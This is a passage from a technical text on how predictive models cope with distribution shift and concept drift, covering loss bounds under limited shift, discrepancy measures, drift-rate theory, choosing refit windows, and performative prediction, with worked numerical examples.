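They also show how badly reweighting can fail. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the old data is 0.7, where the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of the old data and predicts 0 for every new input. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs moves the threshold to 1, so the classifier predicts 1 for every new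 input. This cuts the error rate on the new inputs from 100 per cent to zero if outcomes above 0.9 are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if they have changed to 0. In both cases the learner again has the same data, and some classifier has a fairly low error in both periods.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be new inputs without outcomes, which are often easy to collect.

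### A ceiling from a limit on the shift

One useful assumption is a limit on how far the production law can be from the old law. Let w be the ratio of the new density to the old density of a whole example, input and outcome together. Let r be the chi-square distance, defined here as half the old average of (w − 1)². If the model's loss had mean μ and standard deviation s under the old law, then, because w averages 1,

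true loss − μ = E[(w − 1)(loss − μ)] ≤ √E[(w − 1)²] × s = √(2r) × s

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the delivery model, with μ = 4 and s = 6, a limit of √(2r) = 0.2 gives a ceiling of 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2.

This upper bound is the tightest possible from this information, because some distribution at that distance attains it. That distribution makes a loss of zero 13 per cent less likely and a loss of 34 twice as likely. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same dependence on the standard deviation. For small shifts, this dependence also holds approximately under other smooth measures of distance, such as relative entropy. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) contains a general expansion of this kind for bounded losses.

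Total variation limits how much probability can move, so the bound it gives on future expected loss depends on the range of the losses. If the expected loss is now 4, losses run from 0 to 100, and 2 per cent of the probability can move from the smallest loss to the largest, the future expected loss is at most 4 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.

Since w covers outcomes as well as inputs, the chi-square ceiling allows for concept drift. However, r is difficult to choose because it cannot be determined from the record. Setting √(2r) to 0.2 corresponds to moving the mean of one normally distributed input by a fifth of its standard deviation. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, roadworks that add 2 minutes to every trip correspond to a value of 1.31. The loss then rises to 8, well above the ceiling of 5.2 that 0.2 gives. With the right value of r, the ceiling would have been 11.9.

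The formula may be easier to use in reverse. The delivery model's loss can't reach 7 unless √(2r) is at least 0.5, which corresponds to moving a normal input by about half a standard deviation. The analyst can then judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

In much of the literature, r covers only sampling error. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes several ways to set it for this purpose. With 2,500 held-out examples, one of them makes √(2r) equal to 1.96/50, or about 0.04. The ceiling is then 4.24, the upper end of the ordinary 95 per cent interval. This r shrinks as the sample grows, so it makes no allowance for drift.

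### Fitting for the worst case

An analyst can also choose the model with the lowest ceiling on future loss, which is called distributionally robust fitting. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) gives a version that remains a convex problem, so standard software can find the optimum.

Suppose 80 per cent of trips take 20 minutes, the rest take 25, and the model must predict one number for all of them. Ordinary least squares predicts the mean, 21 minutes. The squared errors are 1 and 16, and across all trips they have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. If √(2r) is at most 0.2, the share of slow trips can lie between 12 and 28 per cent. The robust fit minimises the loss at 28 per cent, so it predicts 21.4 minutes.

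| Share of slow trips in production | Loss when predicting 21 | Loss when predicting 21.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 per cent | 2.80 | 3.28 |
| 20 per cent (no shift) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| 28 per cent | 5.20 | 5.04 |

The robust prediction lowers the upper bound on the loss by 0.16, but it raises the loss by the same amount if nothing changes and by three times as much if the shift goes the other way. It reduces the loss only if the share of slow trips rises above 24 per cent.

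Duchi and Namkoong prove that robustness can also make a fitted model approach the best one more slowly as data accumulate. They report that it often improved performance on real tasks, including on unknown subpopulations and the hardest cases. But Wang, Liu and colleagues later compared methods on tabular data and found that robust ones did no better than ordinary ones. One possible reason is that the worst distribution within a chi-square limit only makes large losses more common, whereas real drift may change the data in other ways.

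### Discrepancy

Chi-square distance counts every change in the data, including changes that don't affect any model the analyst would consider. Suppose a firm's models use only delivery distance. If deliveries move from mornings to evenings while everything else stays the same, the chi-square distance between the old and new distributions may be huge, but no model's loss changes.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a measure that depends on the class of models and on the loss function. Their discrepancy takes two models from the class, h and h′, and treats the predictions of one as the outcomes for the other:

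discrepancy = the maximum, over all h and h′ in the class, of |E_new[loss(h(X), h′(X))] − E_old[loss(h(X), h′(X))]|

This form can be computed from inputs alone. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) also uses a form with the real outcome Y in place of h′(X). By definition, the true loss of any model in the class is at most its old expected loss plus this second quantity, but computing the quantity requires new outcomes. For squared error, the input-only form is a valid substitute if the class contains the regression function, the regression function hasn't changed, and the noise has the same variance at every input.

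Mohri and Muñoz Medina illustrate the discrepancy's advantage over a distance between densities with two tall rectangles of points, one extending upwards and the other downwards. As the rectangles get taller, their overlap becomes negligible and the L1 distance (the total absolute difference between the densities) approaches its maximum of 2. But if the classifiers use only the horizontal coordinate, which has the same distribution in both, the discrepancy is exactly 0. For bounded losses and a model class that isn't too complex, n inputs from each period are also enough to estimate the input-only discrepancy with an error of order 1/√n.

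For linear models and squared error, the calculation is short. If two models have coefficient vectors a and b, their predictions differ by u·x, where u = a − b. The mean square of this difference is uᵀMu, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. The change between periods is therefore

uᵀ(M_new − M_old)u

The largest absolute value of uᵀ(M_new − M_old)u over vectors u of length 1 is the largest absolute eigenvalue of M_new − M_old. If coefficient vectors can have length up to Λ, the difference u between two of them can have length up to 2Λ, so the discrepancy is 4Λ² times that absolute eigenvalue.

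In Example A, where a straight line is fitted to a parabola, the input vector is (1, x). The old second-moment matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new one has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Their difference has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 1.62 and −0.62. If coefficient vectors can have length up to 2, just long enough to include the best new line 2x, the discrepancy is 16 × 1.62 = 25.9, whereas the loss of the fitted line rose by 5.

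The figure is so large because it applies to the worst pair of lines in the class. These lines, 1.05 + 1.70x and its negative, are far apart at the large inputs that became common. No analyst would seriously consider both for the same data. The figure also depends on the square of the limit on the coefficients, so a generous limit makes it much larger.

In Example A, 25.9 is not strictly a guarantee, because the parabola is not in the class of straight lines. The form with outcomes gives 29.6, which the line −0.8 − 1.8x attains, so the ceiling for the fitted line is 3 + 29.6 = 32.6, compared with a true loss of 8. The chi-square ceiling, using the actual distance between the two laws, is lower, at 13.7, because it uses the spread of this one model's losses instead of the worst case over a class.

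A smaller class would give a smaller maximum, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that the local versions of discrepancy in some later theory can't be estimated in the standard adaptation problem.

### What discrepancy leaves out

The input-only discrepancy is zero in Example B, where only the slope changes. Mansour and colleagues' guarantee therefore has other terms. For a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute error, the new loss of a model h is at most the sum of

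1. the lowest new loss of any model in the class;
2. the average difference, on old inputs, between h and the best old model;
3. the discrepancy between the old and new inputs;
4. the average difference, on old inputs, between the best old model and the best new one.

If the outcomes have no noise, the inputs stay at N(0,1) and the slope changes from 2 to 3, the first three terms are zero for the model 2x. The fourth is the average of |x|, 0.80, which equals the model's new loss. An analyst can estimate the discrepancy before any new outcomes arrive, but the fourth term depends on those outcomes, so the guarantee is useful only to someone who already believes that the best model has changed little.

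Mansour and colleagues also use the discrepancy to choose weights for the old examples. For linear models, this means matching the weighted second-moment matrix of the old inputs as closely as possible to that of the new ones, which is less demanding than estimating a density ratio. They tested it with ridge regression on a peaked function, with old inputs on one side of the peak and new inputs on the other, so that the best slopes for the two had opposite signs. In 16 dimensions, the weighted fit's error on the new inputs was lower than the unweighted fit's but higher than that of a model trained on the new distribution. *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) later improved on this with a method that doesn't use one fixed set of weights, and proves a more favourable bound for it.

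### A limit on the speed of drift

An analyst fitting a model usually has no production inputs to compare with the old ones. The analyst can instead assume that the generating process changes by at most some amount Δ from one example to the next.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, studied classification under this assumption, with Δ limiting the L1 distance between successive distributions. He derived necessary and sufficient conditions on Δ for a learner to reach an acceptably low error rate. Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, made the limits nearly exact. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, a measure of flexibility that for linear classifiers is about the number of coefficients. To stay within ε of the best classifier's error rate, a learner can tolerate drift of order ε³/d per example,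 apart from a logarithmic factor. No learner can guarantee this under faster drift.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the tolerable drift rate ε³/d is 0.0001 per delivery, ignoring constants. For a firm with 100 deliveries a week, the law could change by about 1 per cent a week. Halving ε would require drift to be one-eighth as fast. If the outcomes are noise-free and the function that produces them never changes, so that only the inputs drift, the tolerable rate is of order ε²/d, again apart from a logarithm, which is ten times as fast in this example.

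Equivalently, drift at rate Δ causes an unavoidable excess error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) in the worst case. Long later showed that a learner can achieve excess error of this order without the logarithmic factor.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina extended the theory to any bounded loss, including squared error with bounded outcomes, and replaced the L1 distance with the discrepancy. For independent examples, they bound the expected loss on the next example by the sum of the average past loss, the average discrepancy between each past law and the law of the next example, a term for the complexity of the class, and a term for sampling error. A recent window of suitable length balances the discrepancy against the last two terms and gives an excess loss of order (dΔ)^(1/3). Han and colleagues' result for estimating the loss of a fixed model uses a similar balance and has the same power of the drift rate.

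The bound applies only to the next example. For a model that stays in use, the permitted change accumulates. If no model's expected loss can change by more than Δ per period, the loss k periods ahead is at most the current loss plus kΔ. The true loss averaged over the next H periods is then at most the current loss plus Δ(H + 1)/2.

Example B shows how far this ceiling can be above the true loss. The slope rises from 2 to 3 over 20 periods. If the class contains all lines through the origin with slopes from 0 to 4, then Δ, the largest change in any model's expected loss in one period, is just under 0.3, reached by the line with slope 0. The ceiling on the true loss of the model 2x is then about 4.1, and the actual value is 1.36. Δ has to be large enough to cover models that are far off, whose squared loss changes faster than that of a nearly correct model.

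### Loss after the observed history

These drift-rate results assume independent examples. When examples depend on one another, the expected loss tomorrow can differ depending on whether we average over all possible histories or condition on the history so far. Suppose a firm makes one delivery a day, it snows on one day in seven, and the model's expected squared error is 10 on a day after snow and 3 on any other day. Averaged over all possible histories, the expected loss tomorrow is (10 + 6 × 3)/7 = 4, but if it snowed today, the expected loss given that history is 10.

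Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, bound the second quantity, which they call path-dependent. This is the relevant quantity for a decision about tomorrow. Over a long production period, the two quantities usually move closer together because the effect of today's weather fades.

Their bound requires neither stationarity nor any limit on how long dependence lasts. The analyst gives each past example a weight q_t. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all models in the class at once,

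expected loss at T+1, given the path ≤ Σ q_t × loss_t + disc(q) + 2α + M‖q‖√(2 ln(N/δ))

- The first term is the model's weighted past loss, which the analyst can compute.
- The discrepancy disc(q) is the largest amount, over all models in the class, by which the expected loss at T+1 given the path exceeds the weighted average of past expected losses, each given the history before it.
- The complexity of the class enters through α and N. Roughly, N is the number of representative models needed to match the losses of every model in the class to within α along the possible paths. A finer match makes α smaller and N larger.
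- ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights on n examples it is 1/√n, and for any weights that sum to 1, 1/‖q‖² is the effective sample size.

In the snow example, suppose that each day's distribution depends only on whether it snowed the day before. Suppose also that the firm has a record of 2,500 days and that it snowed today. The firm could weight all the days equally or use only the days that followed snow.

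| | Equal weights | Only days after snow |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted past loss, on average | 4 | 10 |
| Discrepancy | at least 6 | 0 |
| ‖q‖ | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| Effective sample size | 2,500 | 357 |

Equal weights give a precise estimate of the average past loss, and the discrepancy accounts for the gap between that average and the future loss. Kuznetsov and Mohri use a similar example, a random walk whose step probabilities depend on its position. Weighting only the past visits to the current position makes the discrepancy zero, even though the walk need not be stationary.

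The discrepancy is unknown in practice because it includes the expected loss at T+1. To estimate it, Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the distributions of the last s examples are close to that of the next one. They split the discrepancy into two parts. The first compares the last s examples with the weighted record, and estimating it from data adds another sampling term. The second compares the next example with the last s and can't be estimated from data, but it is at most Mγ(s + 1)/2 if successive conditional distributions differ by at most γ in total variation. With M = 1, γ = 0.001 and s = 20, this bound is about 0.01.

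Using the bound therefore requires assuming a limit on how fast the process drifts, although the bound appeared to need no assumption about drift. Kuznetsov and Mohri argue from Barve and Long's lower bound that some such assumption is unavoidable. The assumption suits gradual drift much better than the snow example, where the next day's distribution changes abruptly whenever the weather does. After the first snow of winter, data from the last 20 days are of little use for predicting tomorrow.

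The bound's large constants are another obstacle. For squared error and linear or kernel models, the complexity term is of order (log T)² × ‖q‖, which goes to zero as the effective sample grows. But with 2,500 equally weighted examples and every limit in the theorem set to 1, the stated constant makes this term about 3,700, although the loss can't exceed 1. The term would fall below 1 only after several trillion examples. The bound can guide the choice of weights, since it shows what an analyst gains and loses by discarding old data, but it doesn't give a firm a usable limit on future loss to put in a contract.

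### Drift that adds up slowly

A constant limit on the drift rate leaves an excess loss that never goes away, even for a model refitted before every prediction. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, obtain a vanishing average excess by assuming that the sum of all changes up to time T grows more slowly than T, at order T^α with α below 1. Changes of size 1/√t, for example, add up to about 2√T, so α = 0.5. Because this total grows without limit, the process does not have to settle down.

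They also allow dependence between examples, provided that for examples k steps apart it shrinks at least as fast as k^(−ρ) for some positive ρ. Their method refits the model at each step to a recent window, but uses only every k-th example so that the examples are nearly independent. The window and the spacing both grow over time at rates that depend on α and ρ. The analyst doesn't need to know the size of each change or a constant limit on it, whereas most earlier results required one or the other.

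For losses between 0 and 1 and a class of limited complexity, the total excess loss up to time T is of order

T^((3 + (2 + α)ρ)/(3 + 3ρ))

The exponent is below 1, so the average excess per prediction goes to zero, but it can do so very slowly. If α = 0.5 and dependence fades very fast, the average is of order T^(−1/6), and halving it requires a record 64 times as long. If ρ = 1, the record must be about 4,000 times as long.

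The guarantee compares a model with whichever model in the class has the lowest expected loss at each time, averaged over all histories. A model could meet this standard and still have a much larger loss on days after snow than a model chosen for such days. The assumption about total drift also covers the indefinite future. It is consistent with a record of shrinking changes, but the next change could still be as large as the first.

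## Refitting on recent data

Refitting can update a model when the relationship between inputs and outcomes drifts, but the analyst has to decide how much past data to use.

### Weights that depend on age

The analyst can refit by minimising a weighted loss, as in the correction for covariate shift, but with weights that depend on an example's age instead of its input. A window of length k gives each of the last k examples a weight of 1/k and the rest a weight of zero. Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight by a constant ρ, slightly below 1, for each step into the past. With ρ = 0.9, an example ten steps older than the newest has 35 per cent of the newest example's weight, and one 50 steps older has 0.5 per cent.

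The effective sample size is k for the window and, over a long record, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for exponential forgetting. The average age of the data, measured from the next example, is (k + 1)/2 steps for the window and 1/(1 − ρ) steps for exponential forgetting. A window of k = 19 and forgetting with ρ = 0.9 therefore both have an effective sample size of 19 and an average age of 10 steps.

### Learning error and drift error

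Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, separate the effects of having too little data and of having old data. Let m_w be the regression function of the weighted mixture of past laws, which is what a perfect learner would find with unlimited data and these weights. For the next example,

f − m_{T+1} = (f − m_w) + (m_w − m_{T+1})

The learning error is the mean square of the first bracket, and the drift error is the mean square of the second. Under squared-error loss, the excess loss is at most twice their sum.

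The learning error falls as the effective sample size grows. For a linear model with p coefficients, it is of order p divided by the effective sample size, up to a logarithmic factor. For a step function, it falls more slowly, as the effective size to the power −2/3, and the number of steps should grow as the cube root of that size. Ignoring constants, that means ten steps for an effective size of 1,000 and three for 27, so an analyst who shortens the window should also simplify the model.

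The drift error depends on the weights and on how the process changed. Unlike the discrepancy, it does not depend on the class of models. m_w(x) is an average of the past regression functions at x, in which a period counts for more if x was common in it. If only the inputs drift, these functions are all the same, so the drift error is zero. Discarding old data can still help in that case if the model is too simple, like the straight line in Example A, by reducing the learning error.

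The guarantee on the learning error holds for all the weightings considered at once, so the analyst may try many windows and choose one after seeing the data. This guarantee requires bounded losses and dependence that fades over time. The drift error has no such guarantee without assumptions about the drift.

### A mean that rises steadily

Suppose the model predicts a single number. One outcome arrives per step, with noise of variance 1, and its mean rises by 0.05 per step, the same pace as the slope in Example B. The average of the last k outcomes has variance 1/k. Its data are on average (k + 1)/2 steps old, so it is too low by 0.05(k + 1)/2, and the expected excess loss on the next outcome is

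1/k + 0.0025 × (k + 1)²/4

| Window k | Learning error | Drift error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.38 | 6.4 |

The best window is 9 outcomes, which gives an excess loss of 0.17. A window of 100 does far worse than using the latest outcome alone, although it would feel safer to most analysts. Exponential forgetting with ρ = 0.8 has the same effective size (9) and average age (5) as the best window, so its excess loss is also 0.17.

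If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be about four times as long and the excess loss about a quarter as large. A model with more coefficients needs a longer window because its learning error is larger. In the large-sample approximation, the best window for a model with eight times as many coefficients is twice as long if the drift error stays the same.

### A mean that moves at random

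Now suppose the mean follows a random walk, with independent steps of variance 0.01. Exponential smoothing updates the forecast after each outcome:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast)

This is exponential forgetting with ρ = 1 − α. The forecast's next error is (1 − α) times its last error, plus the mean's new step, minus α times the noise in the latest outcome. These three parts are independent, so in the long run the error variance V satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + 0.01 + α², which gives

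V = (0.01 + α²)/(α(2 − α))

The excess loss, V, is smallest, at about 0.105, when α is about 0.095, which gives an effective sample size of 20. No other weighting of past outcomes does better, and if the steps and the noise are normally distributed, no other method does either. The best window, 17 outcomes, has an excess loss of 0.121. The excess loss is only moderately sensitive to α, since a value about three times too large or too small raises it to between 0.18 and 0.20.

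Brock and Nagler cover both kinds of gradual drift with one condition, that the regression function moves by at most κj^ν over j steps. With exponential forgetting, the drift error is at most of order κ²n^(2ν), where n is the effective sample size. A steady trend has ν = 1. A random walk typically moves as the square root of j, so it corresponds to ν = 1/2, and its drift error grows more slowly as n increases.

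### After a sudden break

If the mean jumped once and has stayed constant since, using only the data from after the jump works well if the jump was large but discards too much data if it was small.

Suppose a jump of size Δ happened 100 steps ago in a record of 1,000. A window of s outcomes, with s at least 100, contains a share 1 − 100/s of outdated ones, so its excess loss is

1/s + Δ²(1 − 100/s)²

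| Jump Δ | Best window | Excess loss | Excess loss with the last 100 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.0075 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 114 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

Adding a few older outcomes always helps a little, because the noise falls in proportion to their share of the window, while the squared bias rises with the square of that share, which is tiny when the share is small. Brock and Nagler derive the same trade-off for linear models, step functions and neural networks, using upper bounds on the excess loss. In their simulation, a mean jumps by 0.1 with 256 steps left in a series of 2,048, and their settings imply a best window of about 300 steps.

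An analyst can make better use of the older data by giving each old outcome less weight than each new one, instead of weighting every outcome in the window equally. For the jump of 0.1, giving the 900 old outcomes a combined weight of 47 per cent and the 100 new ones the rest reduces the excess loss to 0.0053. But the analyst has to know the size of the jump to find these weights. The difference between the old and new averages estimates it with a standard error of 0.105, about as large as the jump itself. Old data are most useful after small jumps like this one, which are also the hardest to measure.

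### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

Han and colleagues' adaptive window estimates the loss of models that already exist. Choosing a window for fitting is harder, because every window produces a different model. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solve this for independent examples without assuming a limit on the drift:

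1. Start with r = 1, the newest example.
2. Find the model in the class whose average loss differs most between the newest r examples and the newest 2r.
3. If this difference is at most four times a bound on the sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√r, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, or if the record is too short to double r again, fit the model to the newest r examples.

The excess loss is then at most a constant times the smallest bound for any window, where the bound is the window's sampling error plus the largest discrepancy between the current law and any law in the window. The method works even with a single example from each law. This settled a question that Hanneke and Yang had left open. For linear regression with squared error, step 2 requires maximising a quadratic function of the coefficient vector subject to a limit on its length, which standard software can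 do.

Mazzetto and Upfal's method can also do better than a rule based on the speed of drift. Suppose the law alternates between two nearby versions, changing by 0.001 at each step without ever moving further away. A rule based only on the step size must allow for changes that add up, so it uses a short window and guarantees an error of order 0.001^(1/3) = 0.1. Their method keeps using old data, which are still useful here, and with a long record its guarantee approaches the order of 0.001. For classification, *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* gives a method that needs less computation, but its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

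Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare fitted models instead of searching for the worst model in a class. They fit one model to each candidate window, then test it on the data in every shorter window. A window passes if its model's average loss in each of these tests is at most a threshold above that of the model fitted to the shorter window. The method uses the longest window that passes, so it ignores changes that don't make the fitted model noticeably worse. To save computation, it tries windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and when it detects a change, it permanently drops the data from before that change.

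In the example of the rising mean, the difference in loss is the squared difference between two averages. Suppose the threshold for comparisons on the last i outcomes is 4/i, the square of two standard errors. Ignoring noise, the averages over 16 and 32 outcomes differ by 0.4, and the square, 0.16, is below the threshold of 0.25. The averages over 32 and 64 differ by 0.8, and the square, 0.64, is above the threshold of 0.125. The method therefore selects a window of 32, with an excess loss of 0.71, about four times that of the best window. A threshold of 1/i would lead to a window of 16 and an excess loss of 0.24, but at least 16 per cent of comparisons would then exceed the threshold by chance even without drift. The theory does not fix the constant in the threshold, and analysts can choose it by rolling-origin evaluation.

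To bound the excess loss of their adaptive method, Huang and Wang divide the record into stretches within which the best model moves by less than the sampling error of a fit to that stretch. Under squared error, the bound on total excess loss is proportional to the number of stretches, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this in the worst case. They tested the method on electricity demand and on hospital nurse scheduling, using emergency visits in New York City. In the scheduling problem, relying on data more than six months old led to twice the cost of using only the previous week. The adaptive method's cost was 3 per cent lower than that of the best alternative and 64 per cent lower than that of the worst.

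### Weights estimated from past changes

Older data are sometimes more relevant than the newest data. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, use past data to estimate how much weight each period should get. In their model, each period's distribution is a random distortion of one fixed parent distribution. The distortion makes some kinds of example more common and others rarer, without favouring any direction, and its strength and persistence follow a stationary pattern.

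In large samples, the expected excess loss is then the product of a factor that depends on the model and loss function and a factor that depends on the weights. The second factor is the sum of the sampling error and the mismatch between the next distribution and the weighted average of past distributions. The best weights are therefore the same for every model and loss function that meets the theory's conditions, which include a smooth loss.

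Several familiar rules are special cases. If sampling error dominates, it is best to pool all the data equally. If the distortions dominate and each one depends directly only on the previous one, the newest period gets a large weight and all periods share the rest equally. The equal shares help estimate the parent law, to which the process tends to return. A slightly more complex pattern, in which part of each new disturbance is temporary, gives exponential forgetting plus a small equal share for every period.

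To estimate the weights, the analyst chooses some quantities, such as the average of each input, and finds the weights with which their values in past periods best predict their values in the next. Jeong and colleagues tested this on the volatility of 15 stock indices from 2005 to 2012. Each week they refitted a linear model that predicted the next day's volatility from four measures of the current day's. Their method had a lower squared error than pooling all the weeks or using only the last ten, but it did no better than exponential forgetting (p = 0.57). The estimated weights also looked much like exponential ones. Jeong and colleagues write in their abstract that the method outperforms standard weighting strategies on this task, but it outperformed only two of the three they compared it with.

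Their other regression task was to predict the duration of New York taxi rides in the second half of December 2022, using data from the three previous Decembers. They estimated the weights by comparing travel speeds in November 2022 with those in earlier Novembers, then trained XGBoost on the weighted December data. The weight for 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was usually zero, and 2019 got slightly more weight than 2021. The method did better than pooling the three years, training on 2021 alone, or comparing trip distances instead of speeds. Speed depends on duration, which is the outcome, so comparing speeds can reveal concept drift that the inputs don't show.

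The 100 repetitions in the taxi experiment drew different trips from the same months, so the tiny p-values show only that the result doesn't depend on which trips were sampled. They don't show how often the method would do better in other years. The experiment does illustrate how weights that always fall with the age of the data can favour the wrong period.

### When to refit

A refit costs computing time and checking, and a new version can introduce mistakes. Suppose this cost equals one unit of expected loss over one period, and the excess loss of a model of age a is 0.0025a², as in Example B. Refitting every R periods then costs, per period,

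1/R + 0.0025 × (R + 1)(2R + 1)/6

This is 0.27 for R = 4, 0.19 for R = 8 and 0.30 for R = 16. Refitting every 8 periods gives the lowest value, but any interval from 6 to 11 raises it by at most 10 per cent. The best interval grows roughly as the cube root of the cost of a refit, so it doubles when that cost is eight times as high. If the slope moved by 0.05 in a random direction each period, the excess would be only 0.0025a and the best interval would be 28 periods.

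This calculation assumes that every refit removes the excess loss completely, but a model refitted on a window is already somewhat out of date. For the rising mean, the optimal combination is a window of 7 and a refit every 7 periods.

If outcomes arrive ten periods late, the lowest excess loss for the rising mean increases from 0.17 to 0.62, even with a refit every period, and the best window shrinks from 9 to about 6. Holding back the newest data for validation creates a similar delay, the training lag that Cai and Ye measured.

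Refitting on a fixed schedule suits steady drift, but after a sudden break it may be better to wait for an alarm. Refitting right after the alarm on new data alone can still increase the loss. If a well-estimated mean jumps by 0.1, the old model has an excess loss of 0.01, and a model fitted only to outcomes since the jump does better only after 100 outcomes. If the mean jumps by 0.5, the new model does better after four outcomes.

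Frequent refits also can't compensate for a change that doesn't appear in past data. In Xu's mortgage study, even the model retrained every year set off an alarm.

### Modelling the drift

The analyst can also keep old data and make time an input, so that the model learns how the relationship changes. In the example of the rising mean, a straight line fitted to the last k outcomes and extended by one step has an excess loss of (4k + 2)/(k(k − 1)). With k = 100 this is 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the best window, which holds 9 outcomes. The line can use old data because it has no drift error as long as the trend is straight. But estimating the slope adds error, so the line beats the window of 9 only if the trend has lasted for about 25 steps.

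The effect of adding the date as an input depends on the type of model. A linear model extends its trend indefinitely. A decision tree can only split the past into periods, and it treats every future date as part of the last one. Adding the date to a tree therefore works rather like training on a window of recent data whose length fitting determines.

Seasonal changes need different inputs, such as sin(2πt/365) and cos(2πt/365) for a yearly cycle, where t is the day. A weighted sum of the two can represent a yearly wave of any height and timing, and adding pairs with shorter periods allows sharper shapes. The record has to cover more than one cycle. If deliveries get slower between July and January in a six-month record, the analyst can't tell from that record whether the cause is winter or a lasting trend.

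Cai and Ye examined the internal representations of neural networks and saw that trends and cycles visible in the raw data gradually faded in the deeper layers. They therefore supplied this information explicitly through a temporal embedding, which turns each timestamp into a set of waves like those above plus a trend, and the network learns how to use them. They report that the embedding improved all the models they tested, in addition to the gains from better validation splits.

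Another approach builds drift into a pretrained model for tables, which learns from many other datasets how to make predictions from a new table. Cai and Ye describe a version by Helli and colleagues (2024) that uses a second-order model to learn how causal relationships shift and adapt to the changes. This version addresses the weakness under concept drift that Cheng and colleagues found in an ordinary pretrained model. Cai and Ye left it out of their comparison because it depends on a particular architecture and needs a lot of computation.

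### When a trend ends

A model of the drift is useful only while the drift continues in the same way. Huang and Wang prefer windows of recent data partly because a wrong model of the drift can favour data from periods quite unlike the present.

Suppose an analyst knows exactly the current level and slope of the rising mean and must predict the next 20 periods without refitting. The table shows the average excess loss for three forecasts.

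| What the mean does next | Hold the current level | Extend half the slope | Extend the full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to rise | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Stays level | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Falls at the same rate | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

Extending a trend that ends adds exactly as much to the loss as ignoring one that continues. If the trend is equally likely to end or continue, extending half the slope is best, with an expected excess loss of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for extending all or none of it. If the trend might also reverse, it is best to extend less than half.

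Refitting reduces the excess loss, but not all at once, because the old trend stays in the data. If the mean stopped rising ten steps ago, a line fitted to the last 100 outcomes still predicts 0.45 too high, on average, for the next one. Its excess loss is 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the mean of the last 9 outcomes, which all come from after the change. The line would have had the better rolling-origin scores in the years of steady growth.

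## When the model's own predictions change the data

Refitting moves a model towards the process that produced its recent data. If people act on the predictions, each refit also changes that process. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

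When the predictions of a model f change the data, its true loss is an average over a distribution that doesn't exist until f is in use. Held-out examples were collected when another model, or no model, was in use, so they can't give a direct estimate of that loss, however many or recent they are.

### Performative loss

Perdomo and colleagues proposed the standard framework in 2020. Let P_f be the generating process once f is in use. The performative loss of f is its expected loss on examples from P_f. If g was the model in use before f, then

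performative loss of f = loss of f under P_g + (loss of f under P_f − loss of f under P_g)

We can estimate the first term from data collected while g was deployed. The bracketed term is the effect of replacing g with f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the bracketed term "steering". So a platform with a low performative loss may have made its users more predictable without understanding them any better. The framework leaves out all other causes of drift, so deploying a given model always leads to the same distribution.

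Suppose a repair firm publishes a prediction of how many days each job should take, and its workers tend to use the time they have. Jobs take an average of 1 day plus half the published prediction, with noise of variance 1. Before the firm publishes anything, jobs average 1 day, so the first fit predicts 1 day and has a held-out loss of 1. Once the firm publishes that prediction, jobs average 1.5 days, so the prediction is 0.5 days too low and the true loss is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25.

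The table shows what happens if the firm has plenty of data and bases each refit on the jobs completed since the last one.

| Fit | Published prediction | Mean outcome afterwards | Held-out loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

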